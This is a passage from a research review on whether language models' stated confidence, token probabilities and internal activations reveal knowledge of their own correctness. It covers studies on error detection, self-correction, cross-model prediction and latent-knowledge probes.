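A separate route can also make confidence less informative. Zhao, He and colleagues (*Wired for Overconfidence*, 2026) studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to find the parts that raise confidence ratings on wrong answers. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. They replaced wrong answers with the correct ones and selected the cases in which this sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings. They then traced which connections between components accounted for the difference.

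Removing a network in the middle and late layers eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The network contained only 3,000 of more than 500,000 possible connections. Many of the same components appeared with all three sets of questions.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen with other substitutes to find out what the network responds to. The model had wrongly answered "architect" to a question about Henry Feilden's occupation. The table gives the substitutes for this question and the average change over all the questions tested.

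| Substitute | Example | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

The preference fell by about the same amount whether the substitute was right, wrong or absurd. The network therefore raises confidence in the model's original answer, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. Only about three of its ten most important components were also among the ten most important in the network that retrieves the answer.

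Zhao and colleagues kept only the cases in which the correct answer made the model less confident, which favours this conclusion. When they analysed the cases in which the correct answer made the model more confident, they found a different network that shared none of its top ten components with the first. The models may therefore have another mechanism that does respond to correctness.

Weakening the first network greatly improved calibration. In Llama, it reduced the calibration error on one set of questions from 0.57 to 0.02. Lowering every rating can also reduce calibration error, so this doesn't show that the ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

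Inflation harms discrimination only if it reorders the ratings for reasons unrelated to correctness or creates ties by pushing many of them to the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of these models' token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does.

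## Evaluation that happens after the answer is given

An evaluation that runs after an answer can use time and text that were not available while the answer was forming. Psychologists have studied this advantage in people since the 1960s, when Patrick Rabbitt and his co-workers began to look at mistakes in quick, simple tasks. Yeung and Summerfield (2012) review the results in *Metacognition in human decision-making*. People reliably noticed and corrected their own mistakes without feedback, but did so less well if the stimulus disappeared early or the next one followed soon after. They were apparently still processing the stimulus after responding. Rabbitt compared this to a committee that decides before every vote is in and learns from the late votes that it was wrong.

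In many later models, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, which triggers the response, and then keeps building up. Maniscalco, Odegaard and colleagues (2021) simulated such a model in *Tuned inhibition in perceptual decision-making circuits can explain seemingly suboptimal confidence behavior*. The delay between the response and the confidence rating determines how well confidence separates right responses from wrong ones, as measured by meta-d'. Without a delay, meta-d' is about zero, because the evidence has just reached the same threshold whether the response is right or wrong. During a delay, the evidence tends to rise further after a right response and fall back after a wrong one.

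Late evidence sometimes changes the response itself. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, four volunteers indicated their choice and confidence by moving a hand towards a target. They changed direction on 2.0% to 8.8% of trials, revising the choice, the confidence or both. For three of the four, changing the choice corrected an error significantly more often than it introduced one.

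Correcting a mistake and noticing it are partly separate, however. Yeung and Summerfield describe corrections that began within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the error, and others that people made despite instructions not to. Reporting an error takes longer, and people sometimes don't notice errors they have corrected.

### What a second sample of evidence is worth

Suppose an observer answers yes-or-no questions from one sample of evidence with a d' of 1, so its accuracy is 69%. A second sample, equally good and independent of the first, arrives after the answer. Adding the samples together doubles the distance between the centres of the two bell curves, from 1 to 2. The standard deviation grows only from 1 to √2, because independent noise partly cancels out. The d' of the combined evidence is therefore

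2 / √2 = 1.41

and an observer who waited for both samples would have an accuracy of Φ(1.41/2), or 76%.

An observer that has already answered can use the second sample to judge its answer. On about 21 of 100 questions, the combined evidence favours the opposite answer. The original answer is wrong on 14 of these and right on 7, so switching would gain seven right answers overall. If the observer keeps its original answers but bases its confidence on both samples, its AUROC is about 0.79. That is above both the 0.66 limit for a single bell-curve signal at this accuracy and the know-or-guess observer's 0.775. An ideal observer would need a d' of nearly 2 to reach the same AUROC.

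This surplus exists only because the observer answered early. If it had waited, its confidence would rest on the same evidence, but its d' would be 1.41 and its M-ratio would be 1. A high M-ratio can therefore be a sign of either hasty answers or good self-evaluation.

*Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* (Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts, 2022) demonstrates this effect in people. 32 volunteers judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with instructions to be fast in some blocks and accurate in others. When told to be fast, they responded in 650 milliseconds instead of 832, their accuracy was 76.2% instead of 78.8%, and their M-ratio was 0.74 instead of 0.51. The estimated speed at which evidence built up after the response, relative to before it, did not differ between the two instructions. The M-ratio was higher under the speed instruction because people made more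 premature errors, which are easier to detect, and not because they were better at evaluating themselves.

### Later computation in a language model

A language model receives no new evidence after it answers, because neither the question nor the model's weights change. Any improvement in its confidence has to come from further computation. Even processing the line break after an answer takes another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use the whole answer. A verification prompt, which contains the model's answer and a question about whether it is right, adds more passes. The model can also write out reasoning before or after it settles on an answer.

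The second sample in the example helped because its noise was independent of the first sample's. More computation with the same weights might only repeat the original mistake, but it can help if checking tends to fail on different questions than answering does.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues suggest why this might happen. They compare answering to recall and checking to recognition, which rely on partly different processes in human memory. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may say "Sydney" and realise it is wrong once they hear it. Recognition may succeed where recall has failed because it only has to judge whether an answer fits the question, not produce one.

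### Error detection in Gemma and Qwen

Kumaran and colleagues tested this idea in three stages. Gemma 3 27B first answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. It then received each question with its own answer and judged whether the answer was correct, replying "Y" or "N". Finally, it received its answer and its verdict, and answered the question again. Qwen 2.5 7B did the same with 3,500 questions.

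| | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first attempt | 75.5% | 58.5% |
| Accuracy, second attempt | 79.2% | 63.2% |
| d' of the verdict | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| Right answers endorsed | 98% | 95% |
| Wrong answers endorsed | 68% | 50% |
| AUROC for the verdict, log-probability alone | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| AUROC for the verdict, with verbal confidence added | 0.832 | 0.812 |
| AUROC for success of changed answers, behavioural signals | 0.475 | 0.575 |
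| AUROC for success of changed answers, probe | 0.614 | 0.679 |

The d' in the table measures how well the verdict separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones, not how well the model answers trivia. Gemma endorsed most of its errors, rejecting only 540 of 1,764. But it rejected only about 110 right answers, so roughly five in six rejected answers were wrong.

Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected. It also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just endorsed, which resembles how people sometimes correct errors without being aware of them. About a third of the wrong answers it changed became correct.

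The model used greedy decoding throughout, so random sampling does not explain the 3.7-point gain. But the first prompt forbade reasoning, while the second answers often contained some. GPT-4o graded both attempts, and its grades agreed with exact text matching for 93.2% of first answers but only 83.8% of second ones. This drop is unsurprising because longer answers are harder to match exactly, but it is larger than the gain. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the additional reasoning or from lenient grading.

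**Predicting the verdict.** Verbal confidence improved predictions of the verdict beyond what token probabilities achieved alone, which it would not have done if it were only a readout of them. The improvement was large in Gemma. Among Gemma's wrong answers, verbal confidence predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.737, while log-probability was no better than chance (0.481). In Qwen, log-probability was the better predictor (0.750 against 0.703), but the two together were better than either alone.

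A linear probe at the post-answer position predicted Gemma's verdict even better, with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of behavioural signals and actual correctness. This position comes before the request for a verdict, so the verdict was largely settled before Gemma was asked for it.

In the last comparison, none of the behavioural signals (log-probability, verbal confidence and the strength of the verdict) predicted which of Gemma's 856 changed wrong answers would become right. The probe did somewhat better than chance, and Kumaran and colleagues infer that the activation reflects whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. The effect in Gemma is small, and a control classifier that used only the wording and length of the question and answer reached 0.585 when predicting whether second answers were correct, though perhaps on a different subset.

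Gemma's corrections were far more successful in a task with three possible answers, in which it judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the "neutral" cases that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, 89.6% of the changes that followed a detected error were right. This fits the effect of question format described earlier, since ruling out one of three labels leaves only two.

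Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the post-answer activation influences the verdict. Replacing the answer's tokens with average vectors reduced the d' of Gemma's verdicts from 1.17 to 0.09 on a sample of 1,000 questions. Restoring the original activation at the post-answer position in layer 30 raised it to 0.89. But ablating that position alone had almost no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer held much of the same information. In layer 27, d' was 0.82 after ablating only the last answer token and 0.31 after ablating both positions.

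Qwen showed the same pattern, but replacing the answer's tokens lowered its d' only from 1.44 to 0.83. It could still detect many errors without seeing the answer, probably because the question alone indicated how likely an error was.

### Predicting the verdict is not predicting the truth

Most of these figures describe how well one of the model's judgements predicts another, and a model's judgements could be perfectly consistent but all wrong. To show excess sensitivity, the evaluation has to predict whether the answer is right, and the results on that test are much weaker. Gemma's verbal confidence greatly improved predictions of the verdict but predicted correctness no better than log-probability did (0.74 against 0.76).

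The verdict is no better. Gemma output "Y" for 98% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones. As a two-level confidence rating, the verdict has an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.98 − 0.68)/2, or 0.65, though a graded version might do better.

The probe at the post-answer position shows the same difference. Its score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with correctness. Part of that gap arises because correctness has only two values, which limits how high the correlation can be. But Kumaran and colleagues also trained this probe to predict the verdict, so it presumably reproduces the verdict's mistakes.

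As with the confidence ratings, most of these results provide no evidence that the separate evaluation contains more information than the token probabilities. The exception is the success of changed answers, which is measured against the answer key rather than the model's own judgment. That result suggests some additional information, though it is the probe's weakest result.

### Answers presented as the model's own

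Gemma's verdicts were better when the answers came from another source. GPT-4o wrote wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions, and the prompt attributed them to a "candidate". Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers on the same questions. This comparison exaggerates any favouritism, because Gemma's own errors fall on questions it could not answer, while the candidate's errors covered many that it could. After seeing the candidate's wrong answers, Gemma gave the right one 75% to 83% of the time.

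Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) removed this difference in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* by keeping the answers identical. They presented each of the four options in multiple-choice questions, right or wrong, once as the model's earlier reply and once as part of the user's message, and had the model rate its confidence in the option each time. The table gives the average increase in confidence, in percentage points, when the option appeared as the model's own reply.

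| Source of confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Phrases from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidence values should add up to 100%. In the open models, they totaled 135% to 243% when the user proposed the options and 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would produce the opposite pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

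The increase in confidence was largest for wrong options that the models had rated close to zero when the user proposed them, so it may also make right answers harder to distinguish from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration but did not report discrimination. In their tests, models were less overconfident when their answers were presented as the user's, and this method requires no training.

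*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a similar bias in corrections. Tsui inserted the same error into either the user's message or the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the rate of correct answers was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's reply. Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap, so the models could often correct the error but continued as if it were true.

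Many of the inserted errors were trivial, however, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as coming from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Bias towards their own answers therefore seems to explain only a small share of the real errors that models miss. They may lack the knowledge to catch the rest.

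### When checking is easier than answering

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a general argument that checking an answer should be easier than producing one. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two. Someone who can only check would have to try one candidate after another to find the answer. The argument weakens when a question has many correct answers. For example, it is easy to name a prime number, but it can be hard to tell whether a given large number is prime.

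Models also learn to recognise facts before they can produce them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. At an intermediate stage, the models' accuracy at checking the facts was well above chance, but they almost never produced the facts correctly. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the invented facts much faster than the ability to recognise them.

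Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5.4 with the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. The model gave the right score for 50% of games. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones, an average of 84%. The 84% and 50% are not directly comparable, because guessing gets half of the checks right but almost never produces a correct score.

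A fairer comparison is with a model that can check a score only by recalling the right one and comparing. If it recalls the right score for half of the games and its verdicts on the other half are no better than chance, it will get 75% of the checks right. GPT-5.4 got 84%, so it apparently used something in checking that it did not use in answering. How much it used this depends on how implausible the altered scores were.

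Recognition also has a weakness, which appeared when Davidson and colleagues changed the invented facts. After training on a new cure for the disease, the models named the new cure but still accepted the old one. Recognition may therefore partly reflect familiarity, and a model's own wrong answer is likely to be familiar. Unlike an altered basketball score, which someone else chose, the model's own error is the answer it rated most likely. Checking may therefore be easier than answering in general but still work poorly on the errors that matter for self-evaluation.

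*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Human experts marked each step right or wrong, and each model then judged the steps in its own solutions. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. This is a fairly low bar, because a checker that approved every step would match the share that were right, and one that rejected every step would exceed it if most steps were wrong.

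### Reasoning before and after the answer

Confidence is usually more informative after an answer than before it, but the gain is modest. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models to predict their success before answering and to rate their answer afterwards. Kale also trained linear probes on the activations at both points in five open models. The last column of the table shows a predictor that Kale trained to imitate the later probe's scores using only activations from before the answer.

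| Questions | AUROC of probe before answering | AUROC of probe after answering | AUROC of early predictor trained on the later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.756 | 0.731 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.722 | 0.696 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.668 | 0.652 |

The early predictor achieved more than half of the improvement without access to the answer, so much of what the later probe detected was already present when the model had read only the question. The remaining AUROC difference of 0.02 to 0.03 is a better estimate of what the finished answer adds.

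Reasoning before the answer can have a larger effect. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared models trained to reason at length with counterparts from the same families that lacked this training. All the models wrote some reasoning, answered, and chose one of ten confidence categories. The reasoning models' confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of factual questions, four reasoning models answered fewer questions correctly than their counterparts but had a higher AUROC.

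| Reasoning model | Accuracy of counterpart | Accuracy of reasoning model | AUROC of counterpart | AUROC of reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 51.7% | 49.1% | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview | 51.7% | 47.0% | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| GLM-Z1 | 64.0% | 57.0% | 0.643 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 51.1% | 45.2% | 0.721 | 0.743 |

Greater skill cannot explain these improvements in confidence, but an example from Yoon and colleagues suggests another explanation. A model asked to name a figure from ancient Athens settles on Cleisthenes. Its confidence drops when it considers Pericles and recovers when it rejects him. Considering another answer can show that the first is doubtful without supplying a better one, so on free-form questions reasoning may improve the confidence without changing the answer.

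Coarse ratings may account for part of the difference. On another set of factual questions, Qwen2.5, the counterpart of the first two models in the table, put more than 80% of its answers in two confidence categories. R1-Distill-Qwen spread its ratings more widely, which can raise AUROC by itself. The advantage also wasn't universal, since GLM-Z1 had a lower AUROC than its counterpart on multiple-choice mathematics.

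Training can strengthen the effect of reasoning on confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems, one of these models had nearly the same average confidence before reasoning on the problems it would get right (94%) as on those it would get wrong (91%). After reasoning, the averages were 87% and 65%.

Token probabilities can become less informative at the same time. In tests on models that answer questions about images, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that the final answer's probability rose towards certainty once the reasoning had settled on that answer, even if the answer was wrong. When a model reasoned and answered repeatedly in one conversation, its first answer still had a meaningful probability, but after one more round the probability was close to 1. By then the model was largely repeating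 a conclusion already in the text. So whether reasoning improves a model's confidence depends on which kind a researcher measures.

Reasoning also helps models check answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared models that judged answers with and without reasoning first. On reasoning problems, the models judged 79.85% of cases correctly either way, 16.58% only with reasoning, and 1.72% only without it. Reasoning therefore raised accuracy from about 82% to 96%.

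Many current models check their work before they commit to an answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of responses from reasoning models, compared with 3% to 15% from similar models without reasoning training. A model that does this is like the observer who waits for both samples of evidence, because the later information can improve the answer as well as the confidence. On two-choice questions, reasoning should therefore raise d' and bring an M-ratio above 1 closer to 1. On factual questions with free-form answers, the surplus may persist. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how often GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models produced the right fact, and it did not close the gap between checking and answering.

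## Whether the signal concerns the model's own knowledge or the question's difficulty

Some of the information in a model's confidence is available before there is an answer to check. Kale's probes predicted success from the question alone, and Qwen could still detect many of its errors after Kumaran and colleagues had removed the answer. This early signal might reflect the model's own state, such as whether it has retrieved the fact. Or it might reflect features that make a question hard for any model, such as an obscure subject, in which case accurate confidence would not be a sign of unused knowledge.

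Confidence can have a good AUROC even if it depends only on a question's topic. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about capital cities, getting 45 right, and 50 about minor medieval poets, getting 10 right. It gives the same high confidence to every answer about a capital and the same low confidence to every answer about a poet. There are 55 × 45 = 2,475 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 1,800 of them the right answer concerns a capital and the wrong one a poet, and another 625 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.85. Within each topic, however, confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone who had never used the model could give the same ratings after reading the questions.

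### What the question alone predicts

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found this effect in real data. They gave factual questions to a text encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. With 22.7 million parameters, it was too small to hold much knowledge. They then trained a classifier on its vectors to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. For comparison, they trained another classifier on Llama's own activations, and also used Llama's token probabilities as a predictor when it had to answer in one word. The table gives the AUROCs on the ParaRel questions, first with the same subject areas in training and testing, then with different ones.

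| Source of the prediction | Same subject areas | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder that reads only the question | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Llama's activations | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Llama's token probabilities, one-word answers | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The encoder did well in familiar areas because Llama's accuracy was close to 0% in some and close to 100% in others. Llama's activations also lost much of their predictive value in new areas, so a good part of their signal was about the topic. Token probabilities stayed predictive because using them involves almost no training, which leaves little opportunity to fit to the topics Llama is bad at. Seo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between the activations and the encoder to self-awareness. That interpretation is generous, since a larger encoder might get more out of the question.

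Stated confidence has a similar weakness. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), the ratings of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama were more closely related to the fame of a question's subject than to whether the model knew the fact. Claude's were related to both about equally. Among obscure subjects, models gave higher ratings when they knew the fact, but the correlation was only 0.134, so knowing the fact accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings.

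A model's activations contain a lot of information about how difficult a math problem is. The best linear probes in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) predicted human difficulty ratings for competition problems with a correlation of 0.88. Using problems from the same competitions, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) that activations also reflect a kind of difficulty that differs from human difficulty and better matches the model's own results. But models may share strengths and weaknesses that people don't have, so a signal that differs from human difficulty is not necessarily specific to one model.

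Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, reworded each mathematics problem in seven ways and measured how often a model's answers disagreed. This inconsistency correlated at 0.53 to 0.56 with the share of seven other models that got the problem wrong. Even among problems the model had solved, the correlation was 0.49. For example, Qwen3-8B solved a problem about complex numbers that most of the other models failed, but it gave the right answer to only two of the seven rewordings. Part of what looks like uncertainty specific to one model is therefore difficulty that it shares with other models. The results don't establish whether any of the uncertainty is specific to the model.

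### Models that predict each other

If a model has information about its own correctness that other models lack, it should predict its own successes better than they can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, which both answered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The researchers then trained each model on roughly 10,000 graded answers to predict when it would be right, and trained it the same way to predict when the other model would be right. They tested the predictions on about 3,500 new questions.

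When the predictor could see Llama's answer, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did. This is unsurprising, because Qwen is better at the exam (83.5% against 78.3%) and a predictor that knows the right answer can compare it with Llama's. Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated the test showing the predictor only the question and the name of the model, which made knowing the right answer much less useful.

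| Model answering | Model predicting | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUROC, answer hidden | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 82.8% | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 78.2% | 0.753 | 0.875 |

With the answer hidden, the two models' predictions were about equally accurate, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. But the accuracies are weak evidence for this, because always predicting "right" would score about 83.5% for Qwen and 78.3% for Llama, which is as accurate as any predictor in the table.

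The AUROCs are more informative. Qwen outperformed Llama by 0.031 when predicting Qwen and by 0.006 when predicting Llama, so its lead was 0.025 larger on its own answers. The corresponding differences for two pairs of smaller models in the study were 0.018 and 0.010. All three suggest a slight advantage for self-prediction, but they are small enough to be due to chance with this number of questions. When the answer is shown, the difference for Qwen and Llama is reversed.

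Training on records of other models' mistakes also helped. Qwen3-8B predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.835 after training on its own record, and 0.867 after training on the records of eight models, including its own. The second version had eight times as much data, which may explain the gain. But the eight-model version also predicted Phi-3-mini's correctness better than a version trained on Phi-3-mini's own record (0.876 against 0.853), even though Phi-3-mini was not one of the eight. Most of the skill therefore seems to be a general ability to judge questions and answers.

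### A model's own activations against another model's

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can miss **privileged knowledge**, information about a model's own correctness that cannot be recovered from another model reading the same question. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They recorded activations in every fifth layer at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer.

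For each model, the researchers trained linear probes to predict whether its answers would be right. One probe used the model's own activations, and others used the activations of the other two models. All the probes for a given model were trained on the same record of its right and wrong answers, so a probe on Llama's activations could also learn that Gemma is weak in some subject. A probe on Gemma's own activations would do better only if they contained additional information, such as a sign that Gemma had retrieved the fact.

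On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no general advantage over other models' activations. They did about as well as the best of the others in mathematics for all three models, and on facts for all but Gemma. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best at predicting the other two models, so they may simply represent questions better.

**Why agreement hides an advantage.** The models agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and about 75% of mathematics questions. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, and only one is right on each of the other 20. A predictor based only on which questions the second model gets right would have an AUROC of 0.79 for the first model's answers. Information private to the second model can therefore be mistaken for information about the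 first.

Ashuach and colleagues removed this substitute by testing the probes only on questions where the two models disagreed. They still trained the probes on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to predict whether the second model would succeed and then predicted the opposite for the first.

On these questions, a model's own activations did better than another model's in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. In mathematics they had no advantage, and on one of the two mathematics datasets the other model's activations usually did better. The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers, appeared about 25% to 40% of the way through the network and then grew. This fits the idea that the advantage comes from retrieving facts, which builds up over the layers.

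The advantage is small. Ashuach and colleagues put it at about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. For Gemma on one factual dataset, the AUROC rose from about 0.50 to 0.53, which covers 7% of that distance. When the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B as another source of activations, the gains for the three original models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and seven of the nine were statistically significant. The probes' AUROCs on the disagreements were only about 0.50 to 0.57. These figures are averages over all layers, and with only the best layer, the gains were 0.03 to 0.08.

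Selecting questions by their outcome can itself create a gap between the probes. In the example, the predictor with an AUROC of 0.79 on all 100 questions has an AUROC of 0 on the 20 disagreements, because there the first model is wrong whenever the second is right. A probe on the second model's activations may likewise do badly on the disagreements because the second model's private signal misleads it. The first model's activations would then look better even if they contained only public information about the question. The gap would still be evidence that one of the models has privileged knowledge, though perhaps not the one whose answers the probes predict.

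Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that disagreements are simply harder to predict. They reply that greater difficulty should hurt all probes equally, but the probes on other models' activations got much worse. This answers the objection, but a misleading private signal would produce the same pattern.

The grading may also contribute. The program marked a factual answer correct if the model's reply, of at most 32 tokens, contained an accepted name. Grades could therefore depend on wording, which a model's own activations might predict.

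Most of the signal is available from the question alone. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence listing only its names and nouns, and trained probes on the model's activations for that sentence. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the above-chance AUROC on the factual datasets. On one mathematics dataset they kept 76%, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate a hard topic. On the other, a set of everyday arithmetic problems, they fell to chance.

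### Recall is not the same as truth

A signal can be specific to a model and still not show whether the model's answer is true. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the name and the city often appear together in its training text. The same association would give the right answer to a question about where he taught law. In both cases the model retrieves something it learned about Obama, so a signal that measures retrieval would be equally strong.

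Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this on 12,293 factual sentences that Llama-3-8B had to complete. Llama got 3,506 right. For each error, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. In 1,406 errors, the change was larger than the average for correct answers. They called these errors associated, because the output depended strongly on what the model had learned about the subject. In the other 7,381, which they called unassociated, the model typically gave a plausible answer about someone it had learned little about.

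The table shows how well four signals separated correct answers from each kind of error, in AUROC.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored information, and much less whether the result is true. Page views, which contain no information about the model, did about as well as token probability on both kinds of error.

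An overall AUROC can hide this weakness. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors, so token probability would have an AUROC of about 0.80 on the natural mixture, despite being useless for that 16%. The problem is worst for famous subjects. In the most popular third of the page-view scale, about 29% of errors were associated, compared with 1% in the least popular third.

Cheang and colleagues' method of sorting errors probably exaggerates the contrast, because it counts an error as associated only if the subject strongly shapes the output. Such outputs tend to have high probabilities, as correct answers do. The probes' AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.69 are also above chance, so some information about truth may remain.

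The distinction still matters in practice. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made one kind of error and to keep answering those it got right. It declined 82% of new cases of the same kind after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors.

Asking a second model may not help, because models can learn the same false associations. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model both failed the same 15 of 46 difficult science questions. They chose the same wrong answer on 10 of those, about twice the rate expected by chance. Both models also tended to be confident in these shared errors, though the sample is small.

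### What self-knowledge requires

A confidence signal is evidence of the model's own knowledge, and not just of the question's difficulty, only if it predicts whether the answer is right more accurately than the best outside predictor with the same information. If the signal is taken before the model answers, that predictor should be a capable model given the same question and trained on the same record of right and wrong answers, since a small encoder is too easy to outperform. The signal's advantage should also hold in subject areas absent from the training data.

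When a signal is measured after the model answers, the outsider used for comparison must see the answer too. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, in ordinary text generation, a simple classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on activations. Xiao and colleagues' results with the answer shown also fail to show that a model has an advantage in judging its own answers, since Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did.

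A test of the model's own knowledge also has to hold difficulty constant. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with newer models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared a model's right and wrong answers only between questions that the same number of three other models had solved. Stated confidence still had an average AUROC of about 0.74, so it reflects more than shared difficulty. But three other models give only four levels of difficulty, so the comparison holds difficulty constant only roughly. The tested models also rated their confidence after writing their answers, and an outsider who read those answers might have predicted which were right equally well.

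Zhang and colleagues also estimated confidence by looking up how often a model had succeeded on similar tasks when it had stated similar confidence. Using another model's record on the same tasks lowered the AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets. This again suggests that much of the signal is shared between models and a small part is specific to each model.

The signal counts as knowledge of correctness only if it also separates true answers from wrong ones associated with the subject, especially for famous subjects, where recall is strong in both cases. The factual advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found is the best candidate for self-knowledge so far, but they did not run this test. The whole advantage could come from a signal that retrieval succeeded, and Gemma could have that signal while confidently giving Obama's birthplace as Chicago.

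Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to have privileged access to its internal states and also to represent them as its own. They point out that a simple rule could report "my activations were altered" whenever an activation became unusually large. The report would depend on an internal state and could be reliable, but the rule would involve no self-monitoring. Confidence can similarly depend on private information about retrieval without the model representing that it has retrieved anything. Such confidence would still help find errors and would count as privileged knowledge, but not as introspection in this strong sense.

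## Correct answers a model can recognise but does not produce

Confidence can show that a model's answer is wrong without showing that the model has the right one. To test for the right one, researchers compare several candidate answers to the same question and check whether something in the model favours the correct candidate. Because the question is the same throughout, its difficulty can't explain differences between the candidates.

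### From two candidates to thirty

The simplest version has two candidates, "yes" and "no". Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the correct one in a model's activations without an answer key. They wrote out each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and recorded the activation for each version. From each activation they subtracted the average for all versions with the same answer, so that the words "Yes" and "No" would not dominate the comparison. They then fitted a linear probe that turns the two activations into probabilities, p₊ and p₋, that each version is true. The fitting procedure minimises

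(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 50% to everything.

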